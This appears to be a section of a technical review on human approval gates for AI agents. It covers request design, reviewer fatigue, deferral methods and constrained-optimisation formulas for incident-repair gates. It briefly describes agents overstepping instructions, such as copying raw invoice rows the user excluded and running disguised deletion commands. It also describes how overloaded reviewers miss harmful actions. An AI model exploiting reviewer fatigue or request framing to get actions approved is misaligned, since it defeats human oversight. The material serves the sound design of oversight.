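*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs of approval request on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one design and judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, from agents that handled email, documents or purchasing. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted,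 so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the violation.

The conventional request briefly described the action, and the second design added the action's exact arguments. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but put the consequence into one statement: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and the action would send it to the auditor. It linked that statement to the events supporting it.

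| Design of the request | Harmful requests approved, of 120 | Legitimate requests approved, of 120 | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact arguments | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| With instruction and log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Organised by consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

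Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The evidence that organising those facts helps further is weaker. The consequence design reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ranges from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Decisions took about five seconds less with the consequence design. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each design.

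These differences are large enough to change whether approval is worthwhile. The earlier example assumed a ten-minute wait, with 20% of proposals wrong and each wrong action adding 120 minutes. In that example, approval loses 0.2 minutes per proposal with the conventional request's error rates but saves 6.2 minutes with the consequence design's, even though each decision takes 17 seconds longer.

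The benefit looks smaller when harmful requests are rare. If 2% of 1,000 requests were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, reviewers using the consequence design would stop about six more harmful actions and refuse about 57 more legitimate ones than reviewers using the conventional design. The estimate of 57 is uncertain because it is based on a difference of seven approvals out of 120. Reviewers who rarely see harmful requests may also stop looking for them, which Hossain and colleagues expect to be the main risk in real use.

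The volunteers saw only correct statements of the consequence. In a separate test, the software that would produce those statements flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned no verdict on six. For the checkout, a dry run could supply the statement, for example "This command reinstalls the 14:00 release with its old memory limit." An engineer would probably catch that mistake more often than if the request read only "Roll back checkout". But she might trust an incomplete statement if the dry run had missed something.

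### How accuracy changes with workload

The volunteers judged only 12 requests each, too few to reveal much about fatigue. Other work suggests that accuracy can change considerably within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly recognised as healthy) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The later readings therefore produced more false alarms. If engineers reacted in the same way, tired ones would refuse more good repairs, which is a different failure from approving everything.

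*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who misses more harmful actions as the workload grows. The model uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, such as deploying to staging or running a disguised deletion command. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as forbidden, and counts the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules or a language model give each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the gate sends the reviewer every action whose score reaches a threshold.

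If the reviewer has a capacity of *C* requests, the chance that she correctly stops a dangerous action at position *n* in her queue is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25 requests, the reviewer stops every dangerous action in the first 25. Her chance of stopping one falls to 90% at the 30th request, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Dangerous actions can get through if the gate lets them run without review or if the reviewer wrongly approves them. Turan varied the gate's threshold and recorded the total number that got through either way.

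| Reviewer's capacity | Escalation rate that lets the least danger through | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through when the gate escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action is worse than escalating about two-thirds of them because needless requests take up the time when the reviewer is most reliable. If the gate adds one request to the front of a queue already longer than 65, each later request moves back one place and is reviewed slightly less reliably. With a reviewer capacity of 25, these losses add up to 0.8 of a perfect review. If dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, the extra request is therefore worthwhile only if its action is at least 80% as likely to be dangerous as the average action behind it.

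This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. If the reviewer's reliability stayed constant at any level above zero, escalating everything would let the least danger through. The reviewer's assumed initial reliability is also high, given that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved between a quarter and a half of harmful requests without a long queue. The model leaves out recovery, so the reviewer is as tired after 65 requests spread over a month as after 65 in one night.

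The labels are also uncertain. Turan assigned them alone, and the three raters used to estimate how far people might agree were language-model personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. The study therefore did not measure how real reviewers tire or how often they would disagree.

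The 64% is 80 requests out of 125 actions, and it also applies only to that number of actions. If the agent proposed only 20 actions, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 could check all of them perfectly, and full escalation would be best. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise argues that a percentage does not define an operating policy for a real gate unless the operator also knows how many cases people will receive.

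### How people respond to repeated requests

Software developers already answer many such requests, and their accounts show that they tire of them but also ration their attention sensibly. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

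But 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. If these self-reports are accurate, fatigue may reduce attention to routine requests more than to alarming ones. In Turan's model, however, a tired reviewer is just as likely to miss an obvious catastrophe as a subtle one. The difference matters for incident repair because a harmful restart can look exactly like a routine one.

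These are volunteers' reports of their own behaviour, and people may overstate how careful they are. A high approval rate also doesn't prove carelessness. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, a coding agent, but a reviewer who checked every request would also approve 93% if 93% were good. A gate's log would be more informative if it recorded whether the reviewer opened the evidence before answering.

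Incident reports show that some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let this happen. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the file contains.

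The reports cannot show how often approval fails, because nobody publishes a report when a reviewer stops a bad command. They do show that users may switch off approval requests, a risk that a fatigue curve leaves out. An exhausted reviewer in Turan's model still stops one dangerous action in five, but a user who has switched off the requests stops none. Setting a very high escalation rate may therefore leave the actual rate very low.

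### Reducing the number of requests

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they often made users choose between frequent prompts and automatic review by a language model, with little insight into the model's decisions. In ChatGPT's chat mode, they found no way to approve restricted actions in advance.

An operator can reduce the number of requests or make each one easier to judge.

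| Remedy | Requests the engineer receives | What she judges | Where it suits the checkout incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | One per plan | All the steps, before any has run | A rollback followed by restarts of dependent services |
| Reviewing a batch of finished work | One per session | Changes the agent has made but not yet released | Edits to configuration files |
| Sandbox | None while the agent stays inside | Only requests to act outside it | Diagnosis and trial repairs |
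| Better previews | The same number | The consequence of one action | A rollback or failover |

Approving a plan carries the same risk as approving grouped requests, because one wrong diagnosis can lead to several harmful steps. Salerno and colleagues report that 48 participants in a study by Jieyu Zhou and colleagues preferred to confirm some steps in the middle of a task, because an early error can otherwise force the agent to start again. For an incident plan, a natural checkpoint is after the first repair.

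Approving general rules in advance seems less promising. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that the participants wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review actions automatically. Most of the overreaching actions went ahead because a person explicitly approved them. Participants had also set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when the agent was about to act.

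Batch review works well where the agent's changes can wait. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can inspect the effects and return to an earlier state. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions to the user. In 11 other tasks, where commands had hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and undid the effects in eight. In the remaining three, the changes were still in the separate area, where the user could reject them.

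This approach cannot hold back every action for later review. Once an agent has read a password, no review can undo the leak, so YoloFS prompts a person before the agent reads sensitive files. A rollback of a live service is also hard to hold back, because it doesn't help customers until it takes effect. Batch review therefore suits preparing a repair better than carrying it out.

Sandboxes remove approval requests only while the agent can do its work inside them. In 41 of the 290 reports, the sandbox was either too strict for legitimate work or too permissive to prevent harm inside it. When a command fails in the sandbox, some products ask the user whether to run it again outside. Zhong and colleagues write that these repeated questions push users to disable the protection.

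Previews don't change the number of requests, and they take longer to read. At Hossain and colleagues' median times, 20 requests with the consequence design would take about six minutes longer than 20 conventional ones. If the operator can avoid half of the requests by other means, the remaining 10 with the consequence design would take less than a minute longer than the original 20 conventional ones.

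The "always allow" button also reduces the number of requests, but as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out, current products have no principled way to narrow the permissions again. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve requests when they are tired or facing a deadline. An operations gate could let "always allow" permissions expire when the incident ends.

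### Learning when to defer

So far the gate has ranked actions by risk. Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods that also considers whether the person would do better. The system learns to make a decision and to predict when an expert's decision is more likely to be right. In the standard version, it hands over a case when

chance that the expert is right ≥ the system's confidence in its own best answer

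A fixed confidence threshold doesn't account for how likely the person is to be right. Suppose the agent is 70% confident that the 14:00 release caused the slowdown. It should ask the on-call engineer if she would be right 85% of the time in such cases, but rely on its own answer if she has just woken up and would be right 60% of the time.

The standard rule counts all errors equally and ignores the time spent waiting. DeCCaF, a method Turan describes, gives different errors different weights and limits how many cases each expert receives. Both features are useful for an operations gate, because a mistaken restart and a mistaken deletion do very different amounts of harm, and a specialist can answer only so many questions in a shift. DeCCaF still assumes that an expert's error rate doesn't change with workload.

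*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the expert's accuracy is constant. In FALCON, the system it presents, a simulated expert's accuracy improves during a short warm-up and then declines with each case she receives. Cases that the AI handles don't tire her. The system learns when to send her a case, subject to a minimum and a maximum share of cases. With limits of 55% and 65%, for example, the AI handles about 40% of the cases.

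FALCON was more accurate than four earlier methods on four sets of images, whatever share of the cases the AI handled. The experts were simulated using the same kind of fatigue curve that the system was trained on, so the advantage may be smaller with real people. On one set of images, the AI was right 65% of the time, while the simulated experts peaked at 80 to 100% and eventually fell to between 40 and 50%, so the AI was more accurate late in a session. If a tired engineer were still more accurate than the agent, giving her fewer cases would save her effort but increase errors.

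Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the expert was right in recent cases rather than assuming a particular fatigue curve, so it can also respond if she recovers after a break. It outperformed standard learning to defer on general images, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts were again simulated, although the image test used accuracy curves from real annotators.

An operations gate would have difficulty getting the feedback this method needs. If an engineer approves a rollback, response times soon give some indication of whether she was right, but if she refuses it, often nobody learns whether it would have worked. Mistaken approvals would therefore be easier to detect than mistaken refusals, and the gate could wrongly rate a reviewer who refuses almost everything as very accurate.

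### When requests exceed what people can review

One failure that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, is oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. According to *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), once agents produce decisions far faster than people can meaningfully verify them, approval becomes a formality that no longer affects which actions run. The approval queue also delays every repair. In the earlier example, where the wait is ten minutes and each wrong action loses 120 minutes, a reviewer who catches only 20% of the wrong actions lengthens incidents by more than five minutes on average, even if she never refuses a good one.

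Sources disagree about what to do when escalations overload reviewers. Turan and Zhang and colleagues reduce the reviewer's load by letting the AI decide more cases alone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) instead proposes that a flood of escalations should narrow what the agent may do or trigger a requirement for a second approver. The second approver might catch errors that the first missed, but would also double the review work when reviewers are already overloaded.

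The better response depends on what happens if the agent doesn't act. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the minutes of harm it then adds, and *S* the minutes of harm it prevents if it is right. Running the action without review is better than leaving it undone when

(1 − *p*) × *S* > *p* × *L*

If a wrong action adds 120 minutes of harm and a good one prevents ten, the agent should act as long as fewer than 7.7% of such actions are wrong. For a tidying-up task that prevents only one minute of harm, the limit is 0.8%. When reviewers are overloaded, it can therefore make sense to let the agent restart a failing service without review but have it stop routine maintenance.

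For irreversible actions, *L* may be so large that no realistic error rate justifies running them unreviewed. They should wait for an engineer's review, even if that prolongs the outage. If the agent drops its optional work first, the engineer has more time for these reviews. This seems a better general policy than loosening every threshold or restricting every action, although no experiment has compared the three in real operations.

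Letting more actions run unreviewed loosens the gate most during the largest outages, when a wrong action may do the most damage. The operator should therefore decide beforehand which actions can skip review, and the log should mark them as unreviewed. If an engineer instead approved them without reading, the approval would look like a real check to anyone who investigated the incident later.

The operator also needs to know how many requests people can review carefully. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises measuring the review process before adding more checks, including how long the evidence takes to obtain, where reviewers stop checking and how often they approve without looking at the evidence. It gives no universal limit for review time. If measurements show that an engineer can handle eight requests in a shift, the gate should reserve them for the actions where review prevents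 the most harm, which may not be the ones the agent is least sure about. For example, a 2% chance of deleting the order database deserves review more than a 30% chance of an unnecessary restart.

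## Writing the tradeoff as a constrained optimisation problem

An engineer who can review only eight requests in a shift needs a rule for choosing which eight. Constrained optimisation provides one. The operator picks one quantity to make as small as possible and sets limits on the others. For a gate, the problem could be

minimise expected time to mitigate, subject to
expected harmful actions ≤ *h* and expected review minutes ≤ *m*

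The operator chooses *h* and *m*. The solution is the share of each kind of action that the gate should hold for review.

### An example with three kinds of action

Suppose agents propose 100 actions a month: 60 restarts, 30 rollbacks and 10 database failovers. A review takes eight minutes and catches 80% of harmful actions. For simplicity, assume that the engineer answers immediately and never refuses a good action, and that harmful actions do damage but don't lengthen the incident. Each review then delays a repair by eight minutes, so the fastest gate that meets the limit on harm also requires the fewest review minutes.

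| Action | Proposals | Share harmful | Expected harmful actions | Harmful actions stopped per review | Review minutes per harmful action stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database failover | 10 | 20% | 2.0 | 0.16 | 50 |
| Rollback | 30 | 5% | 1.5 | 0.04 | 200 |
| Restart | 60 | 1% | 0.6 | 0.008 | 1,000 |

Without review, the operator should expect 4.1 harmful actions a month. The most efficient way to reduce that number is to review failovers first, then rollbacks, then restarts.

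| What the engineer reviews | Review minutes | Harmful actions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4.1 |
| All failovers | 80 | 2.5 |
| All failovers and 12.5 rollbacks | 180 | 2.0 |
| All failovers and rollbacks | 320 | 1.3 |
| Everything | 800 | 0.82 |

If the limit is 2.0 harmful actions, the gate has to hold every failover and an average of 12.5 rollbacks. Tightening the limit to 1.9 would take another 2.5 rollback reviews, or 20 minutes, so the shadow price at this limit is 200 minutes per harmful action avoided. Once the engineer reviews every rollback, only restarts are left to review, and the shadow price rises to 1,000 minutes. An operator who chose a limit of 1.2 over 1.3 because it sounded a little safer would add 100 minutes of review a month.

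Review alone cannot meet a limit below 0.82 harmful actions, because the engineer misses a fifth of them even when she sees them all. To meet a limit of 0.5, she would have to catch about 88%. The gate could also refuse all failovers and hold every other action for review. That would leave 0.42 harmful actions and take 720 minutes of review, but it would block eight good failovers a month.

The two limits can also conflict. With only 120 review minutes available, the engineer can check all the failovers and five rollbacks, which leaves 2.3 harmful actions. No choice of reviews then satisfies a limit of 2.0, so the operator has to find more reviewers, improve the automated checks or take an action away from the agent.

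Harmful actions usually lengthen incidents, which lowers the shadow price. If each one adds 60 minutes, reviewing a failover saves 9.6 minutes on average and takes eight, so the gate should hold failovers for review even without a limit on harm. Reviewing a rollback saves only 2.4 minutes on average and takes eight, a net loss of 5.6. The shadow price at a limit of 2.0 therefore falls from 200 to 140 minutes. If each harmful action added more than 200 minutes, the fastest gate would already review every rollback, and the limit would make no difference.

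### How a weighted sum trades safety for speed

The operator could instead assign each harmful action a penalty in minutes and minimise review minutes plus total penalties. The gate should then review an action whenever the penalty exceeds the action's value in the last column of the first table. With a penalty of 250 minutes, the gate holds failovers and rollbacks but lets restarts run, and 1.3 harmful actions remain.

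Suppose reviews take 12 minutes instead of eight. Stopping one harmful rollback then takes 300 minutes of review, more than the 250 minutes the objective assigns to one harmful action, so the gate stops holding rollbacks. Expected harm almost doubles, to 2.5, although the rollbacks are as dangerous as before. With a limit of 2.0 on expected harm, the gate would still hold the same 22.5 actions, and the operator would see review time rise from 180 to 270 minutes.

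Minimising a weighted sum can miss the setting the operator wants. With a weight between 50 and 200 minutes per harmful action, the gate leaves 2.5 harmful actions. With a weight between 200 and 1,000, it leaves 1.3. At exactly 200, both settings give the same sum, so minimising it does not single out the 2.0 the operator wants.

Limits also have a drawback, because they don't distinguish easy improvements from difficult ones. A gate that meets a limit of 2.0 gains nothing by going to 1.9, even if that would take only a minute. Operators should therefore check the shadow price whenever they set or revise a limit.

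### When some harms are worse than others

The example gives every harmful action a score of 1. Suppose instead that a bad failover scores 10 because it loses recent orders, a bad restart scores 8 because it loses unsaved orders held in memory, and a bad rollback scores 1 because it only wastes time.

| Action | Severity of a harmful one | Severity prevented per review | Review minutes per point prevented |
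|---|---|---|---|
| Database failover | 10 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Restart | 8 | 0.064 | 125 |
| Rollback | 1 | 0.04 | 200 |

Restarts now come before rollbacks in the review order, as they do whenever a harmful restart is more than five times as bad as a harmful rollback, because rollbacks are five times as likely to be harmful. Without review, the expected severity is 26.3 points a month. Meeting a limit of 8 points takes about 370 review minutes in the new order, and about 460 if the engineer still reviews all the rollbacks before any restarts.

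Severity points are still a single score, so if losing orders is unacceptable at any speed, it needs a limit of its own.

### What each kind of limit controls

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a reward. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes constraints that must hold at every step from constraints on the total cost, which can limit either the expected total or the probability that the total exceeds a threshold. An operator can apply any of these constraints to a gate, but each leaves something uncontrolled.

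| Kind of limit | Example | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Never delete an order database | Harm from permitted actions |
| Limit on an average | At most 2.0 harmful actions per 100 proposals | Bad months, and how severe each harm is |
| Limit on a probability | At most 0.1% of incidents lose orders | How many orders those incidents lose |
| Limit on the average of the worst cases | At most 50 lost orders, on average, in the worst 1% of incidents | Frequent small harms |

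A veto works well when software can check the rule exactly, such as a ban on commands that scale a service to zero. A rule like "never make stored orders unreadable" is harder to enforce because the gate has to predict whether a rollback would break it, and the veto is only as reliable as that prediction. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* calls the first kind of rule an explicit constraint and the second an implicit one.

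Vetoes can also enforce a limit on a total. In *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), a study of mobile networks, the controller cannot switch on a base station that has too little of its energy budget left. This keeps the total within budget in every run, whereas a limit on the expected total would allow some runs to exceed the budget. A gate could similarly block a fourth restart in the same incident, though it would sometimes block a restart that would have worked.

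A limit on the average number of harmful actions allows wide variation from month to month. If harmful actions occur independently at an average of 2.0 a month, about a third of months will have three or more, and one in 20 will have at least five. Assuming independence is optimistic, because one wrong diagnosis can lead to several harmful repairs. An agent that did no harm for 49 months and then took 100 harmful actions in the 50th would have the same average.

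Limits on probability address such clusters directly, but they are hard to verify when the outcome is rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of incidents cause lost orders, a team would need to see about 3,000 incidents without a loss. At 40 incidents a quarter, that would take almost 19 years. Small risks also add up over many actions. If each action has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent actions is 63%.

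An operator can sometimes limit the probability of any unsafe event by limiting the average number of them. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets up the costs so that a run's expected number of unsafe steps can't exceed a small number δ. The chance of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number, so it can't exceed δ either. However, an agent can meet a limit on the probability and still break the same limit on the average. If one incident in 2,000 had ten data losses and the others had none, 0.05% of incidents would lose data, but the average would be 0.005 losses per incident. This agent would meet a limit of 0.1% on the probability but break a limit of 0.001 on the average, so using the average as a substitute can rule out gates that are safe enough.

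The last row of the table is a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes as the expected loss in the worst cases. Unlike a limit on probability, it distinguishes an incident that loses ten orders from one that loses 10,000. But it needs even more data, because 1,000 incidents provide only ten observations of the worst 1%.

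Several kinds of limit can apply to the same action. Bilal and colleagues give four example conditions for a repair. The 99th-percentile response time must stay below a maximum with high probability, the service must keep a minimum error budget (the amount of failure that its reliability target still allows), the repair may affect only a limited number of users, and critical services must remain reachable. Bilal and colleagues prefer exact limits to probabilistic ones where they are available.

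### Decisions that affect later decisions

The three-action example treats each proposal separately. In a real incident, a refused rollback leads to another proposal, a failed restart leaves the service in a new condition, and each review adds to the engineer's fatigue. A constrained Markov decision process can represent such sequences. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) uses one to describe how a language model chooses its words under safety constraints, and the same components can describe a gate.

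- The state is everything relevant at one moment, such as the evidence, the current proposal, earlier attempts and the length of the review queue.
- The actions are the gate's options: allow, do a dry run, hold or refuse.
- The transition probabilities describe which state is likely to follow each choice.
- The reward is what the gate should maximise, for example minus one for every minute of harm to users.
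- Each cost has its own budget. Here the costs are harmful actions and review minutes.

A policy is a rule that gives the gate's choice in every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total costs stay within all the budgets. Hard vetoes can be added by removing the forbidden options from a state. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which applies the model to assistants that offer help unasked, uses both budgets for the totals and a separate condition that every action must be admissible.

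Many versions of the model, including Chen, As and Krause's, discount later rewards and costs. This can be a mistake for incident response. With a discount of 1% per step, a harmful action at step 100 counts for only 37% of one at the start, so a policy could meet its budget partly by delaying harmful actions. Incidents end, so the operator can add up the costs without a discount.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to turn each limit into a price. The result is the Lagrangian,

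expected minutes of harm + λ × (expected harmful actions − *h*) + μ × (expected review minutes − *m*)

For fixed multipliers λ and μ, the gate minimises this sum as if there were no limits. The solution method then adjusts the multipliers until the limits hold. The resulting values are called shadow prices. The formula looks like the weighted sum above, but the operator sets the limits and the multipliers follow from them. If reviews become slower, λ rises and the gate continues to hold rollbacks.

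Ray derives the resulting decision rule for a gate that can only allow or block. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is harmful, *b* the cost of blocking a good one, and *G* how much worse the rest of the incident is expected to be after a block than after an allowance, with future harm counted at the same price λ. The gate should block when

λ × *p* − *b* × (1 − *p*) ≥ *G*

With λ = 200 minutes and *b* = 10 minutes, the left side is 32 for a failover, 0.5 for a rollback and −7.9 for a restart. The gate should therefore block the failover unless blocking it makes the rest of the incident more than 32 minutes worse. The rollback decision depends almost entirely on what the agent would do next. The gate should block the rollback if the agent would then propose a better repair, and allow it if the agent has no other repair to propose.

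A fixed risk threshold leaves out *G*, which can greatly increase the expected cost. Ray calculated the best possible gates for a small invented model in which the agent may try again after a block. With at most 5% of episodes allowed to become unsafe, a gate that used the whole episode history had an expected cost of 0.55, compared with 0.86 for a gate that used only the current risk score and step number, and 1.14 for a fixed threshold. The size of the difference is specific to this model, but using the history should help any gate whose refusals change what the agent proposes.

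### Adjusting the multiplier

Computing the right λ directly requires the transition probabilities, which operators rarely know. Training methods find it by trial and error instead. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes the standard rule, which compares the average cost of recent episodes with the budget. In its simplest form,

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (measured harm − limit))

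The price rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls while harm is below it, but never becomes negative.

In the three-action example, with a harm limit of 2.0, a step size of 100 and λ starting at zero, the gate reviews nothing in the first month. Harm is 4.1, so λ rises to 210. The gate then reviews all failovers and rollbacks, harm drops to 1.3, and λ falls to 140. Now the gate reviews only failovers, and λ rises again. Its next values are 190, 240, 170, 220 and 150. λ keeps moving around 200, the shadow price from the table, and the gate keeps switching between these two policies.

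This calculation uses expected harm, but real counts would be noisier. A month with an expected 2.5 harmful actions could easily have none or five, and λ would then move by 200 or 300 at once. A smaller step size or an average over several months would steady λ but make the gate slower to react.

Harm also exceeds the limit while the multiplier is still too low, as in the first month here. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* switches off its hard budgets during training so that the controller can learn from violations. Neither is acceptable on a live service, so this training belongs in a simulator or a test cluster. The study also keeps its multipliers constant within each episode, so a gate trained this way does not become stricter as an incident uses up its budget unless the remaining budget is part of the state or a veto enforces the limit.

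### Why the best policy may choose at random

To meet the limit of 2.0, the gate had to review 12.5 of 30 rollbacks. If it cannot tell the rollbacks apart, a fixed rule must review all or none of them. Reviewing none leaves 2.5 harmful actions, which exceeds the limit, so the best fixed rule reviews them all and takes 320 minutes. A gate that holds each rollback for review with a probability of 42% takes 180 minutes on average and meets the limit on expected harm exactly.

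*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) studies the same effect in problems such as planning a Mars landing. It shows that randomising can lower the expected cost, and that the reduction equals the duality gap, which is the difference between the cost of the best fixed solution and the value the Lagrangian method finds. In the example, the gap is 320 − 180 = 140 minutes.

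The optimal solution needs little randomness. According to *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012), a problem with one limit has an optimal solution that mixes two fixed policies, which differ in only one state. Here, both policies hold failovers and allow restarts, and differ only on rollbacks. Each further limit can add one more policy to the mix.

The gate could choose between the two policies at random, either once at the start of each month or separately for each rollback. Both methods give the same average number of harmful actions, but with the monthly choice, some months have an expected 1.3 harmful actions and others 2.5. Choosing separately for each rollback keeps the expected number close to 2.0 every month, which is probably easier to defend.

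The right probability also depends on the mix of incidents. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state example in which the best policy is usually random and depends on how often the process starts in each state. In the three-action example, if the agents proposed 20 failovers and 20 rollbacks instead of 10 and 30, the gate would have to hold 50% of the rollbacks, up from 42%.

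Engineers may reasonably dislike a gate that treats two identical rollbacks differently, especially if the one it allowed went wrong. Vetoes should never depend on chance, and better information can reduce the need for randomness elsewhere. If the dangerous rollbacks are those that cross a change in the format of stored orders, the gate should hold those and let the others run, which could meet the limit with fewer reviews than choosing at random.

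### When the estimates are wrong

The optimal solution sends no more actions for review than the limit requires, so it has no margin for error. Suppose the 5% harm rate for rollbacks comes from five harmful cases in 100. The true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. If it is 8%, a gate designed for a limit of 2.0 harmful actions lets through 2.6. If the rate is 5% but the engineer catches 60% of harmful actions instead of 80%, the gate lets through 2.5. With both errors, it lets through 3.2.

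The chosen setting can exceed the harm limit even when the harm estimates are unbiased. If its estimated harm equals the limit, its true harm will be above the limit about half the time. Choosing the setting with the best objective value from many that appear to meet the limit also tends to favour settings whose harm was underestimated by chance.

The operator can aim for a stricter limit than the real one, and the shadow price gives the extra review time this margin requires. Aiming for 1.6 instead of 2.0 takes 80 more review minutes a month. With that margin, harm would stay just below 2.0 even if 8% of rollbacks were harmful, unless the engineer also missed more of the harmful ones.

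Ray's experiments show that when data are scarce, keeping a margin can mean blocking many harmless instructions. Language models acting as judges separated 35 harmful instructions from 97 harmless ones, and a calibration procedure set each judge's threshold to keep its miss rate below a target. With a target of 20%, one model, Gemma-2-9B, had an estimated miss rate of 13.8%, but the upper confidence bound was 26.4%, above the target. With a target of 10%, the upper bound fell to 2.1%, but the judge blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. With a target of 5%, the procedure made all 23 judges block every instruction.

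Measuring the average precisely takes many proposals. The operator would need about 19,000 to estimate a rate of 2.0 harmful actions per 100 proposals to within 0.2 at 95% confidence, and would have to recognise every harmful action among them. A confidence statement about an average is also easy to misread, because 95% confidence that the average across incidents is acceptable does not mean that 95% of incidents are acceptable. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its method selects keeps the expected cost within the limit, but notes that this does not guarantee that the cost stays within the limit in every run.

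### Two published templates

Bilal and colleagues propose a formula for choosing a repair during an incident. Among the permitted mitigations, the agent should pick the one with the smallest

impact + λ × risk

subject to the action passing the gate, which enforces policy, approvals and required checks. An action that fails the gate stays forbidden however good its score is.

Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, proposes a similar formula for coding agents. It chooses the execution plan with the largest

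expected value − λ × cost − μ × expected failure loss − ν × human attention

subject to mandatory rules on security, policy and service targets. The value counts only changes that pass all the required reviews and tests.

| | Bilal and colleagues | Bhati |
|---|---|---|
| What the formula chooses | One mitigation | A plan for a coding task |
| What it trades off | Impact and risk | Value, money, failure loss and human attention |
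| What it never trades off | Passing the gate | Security, policy and service targets |
| Human review | Can be a condition of the gate | Has a price |
| Source of the weights | Calibration on a stated benchmark | The organisation's policy |

Both formulas are weighted sums with hard constraints. The constraints rule out forbidden actions however much time they would save, but among permitted actions a gain in speed can still outweigh added harm. Bhati describes money, risk and human attention as three budgets, and a figure shows the acceptable plans as those that stay within all three. The formula, however, weighs each of them against the plan's value, so a valuable enough plan could use any amount of reviewers' time unless a mandatory rule capped it. Bilal and colleagues set separate budgets for tool calls, text processed and time, and cap the probability that an action breaks a rule. They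 leave the value of that probability for each deployment to estimate, using a check that is independent of the agent. Their formula has no term for the engineer's time.

Neither publication fits its weights to data or tests its formula. Bilal and colleagues call theirs a proposed template, and Bhati lists the autonomy budget among constructs that still need validation.

The missing weights determine which action the agent should choose. Suppose a rollback would leave the checkout slow for eight more minutes with a 5% risk of harm, while a failover would take three minutes with a 20% risk. Under Bilal and colleagues' formula, the agent should choose the failover if λ, the weight on harm, is below about 33 minutes, and the rollback if it is higher. An operator who has no direct way to choose between a λ of 20 and one of 50 could instead set a limit on harmful actions and use its shadow price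 as λ. At the shadow price of 200 minutes from the three-action example, the agent would choose the rollback. The shadow price is only as reliable as the estimated harm and catch rates used to calculate it. If the engineer caught 60% of harmful actions instead of 80%, it would rise from 200 minutes per harmful rollback stopped to 267.

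## A worked case: learning a gate for microservice repair

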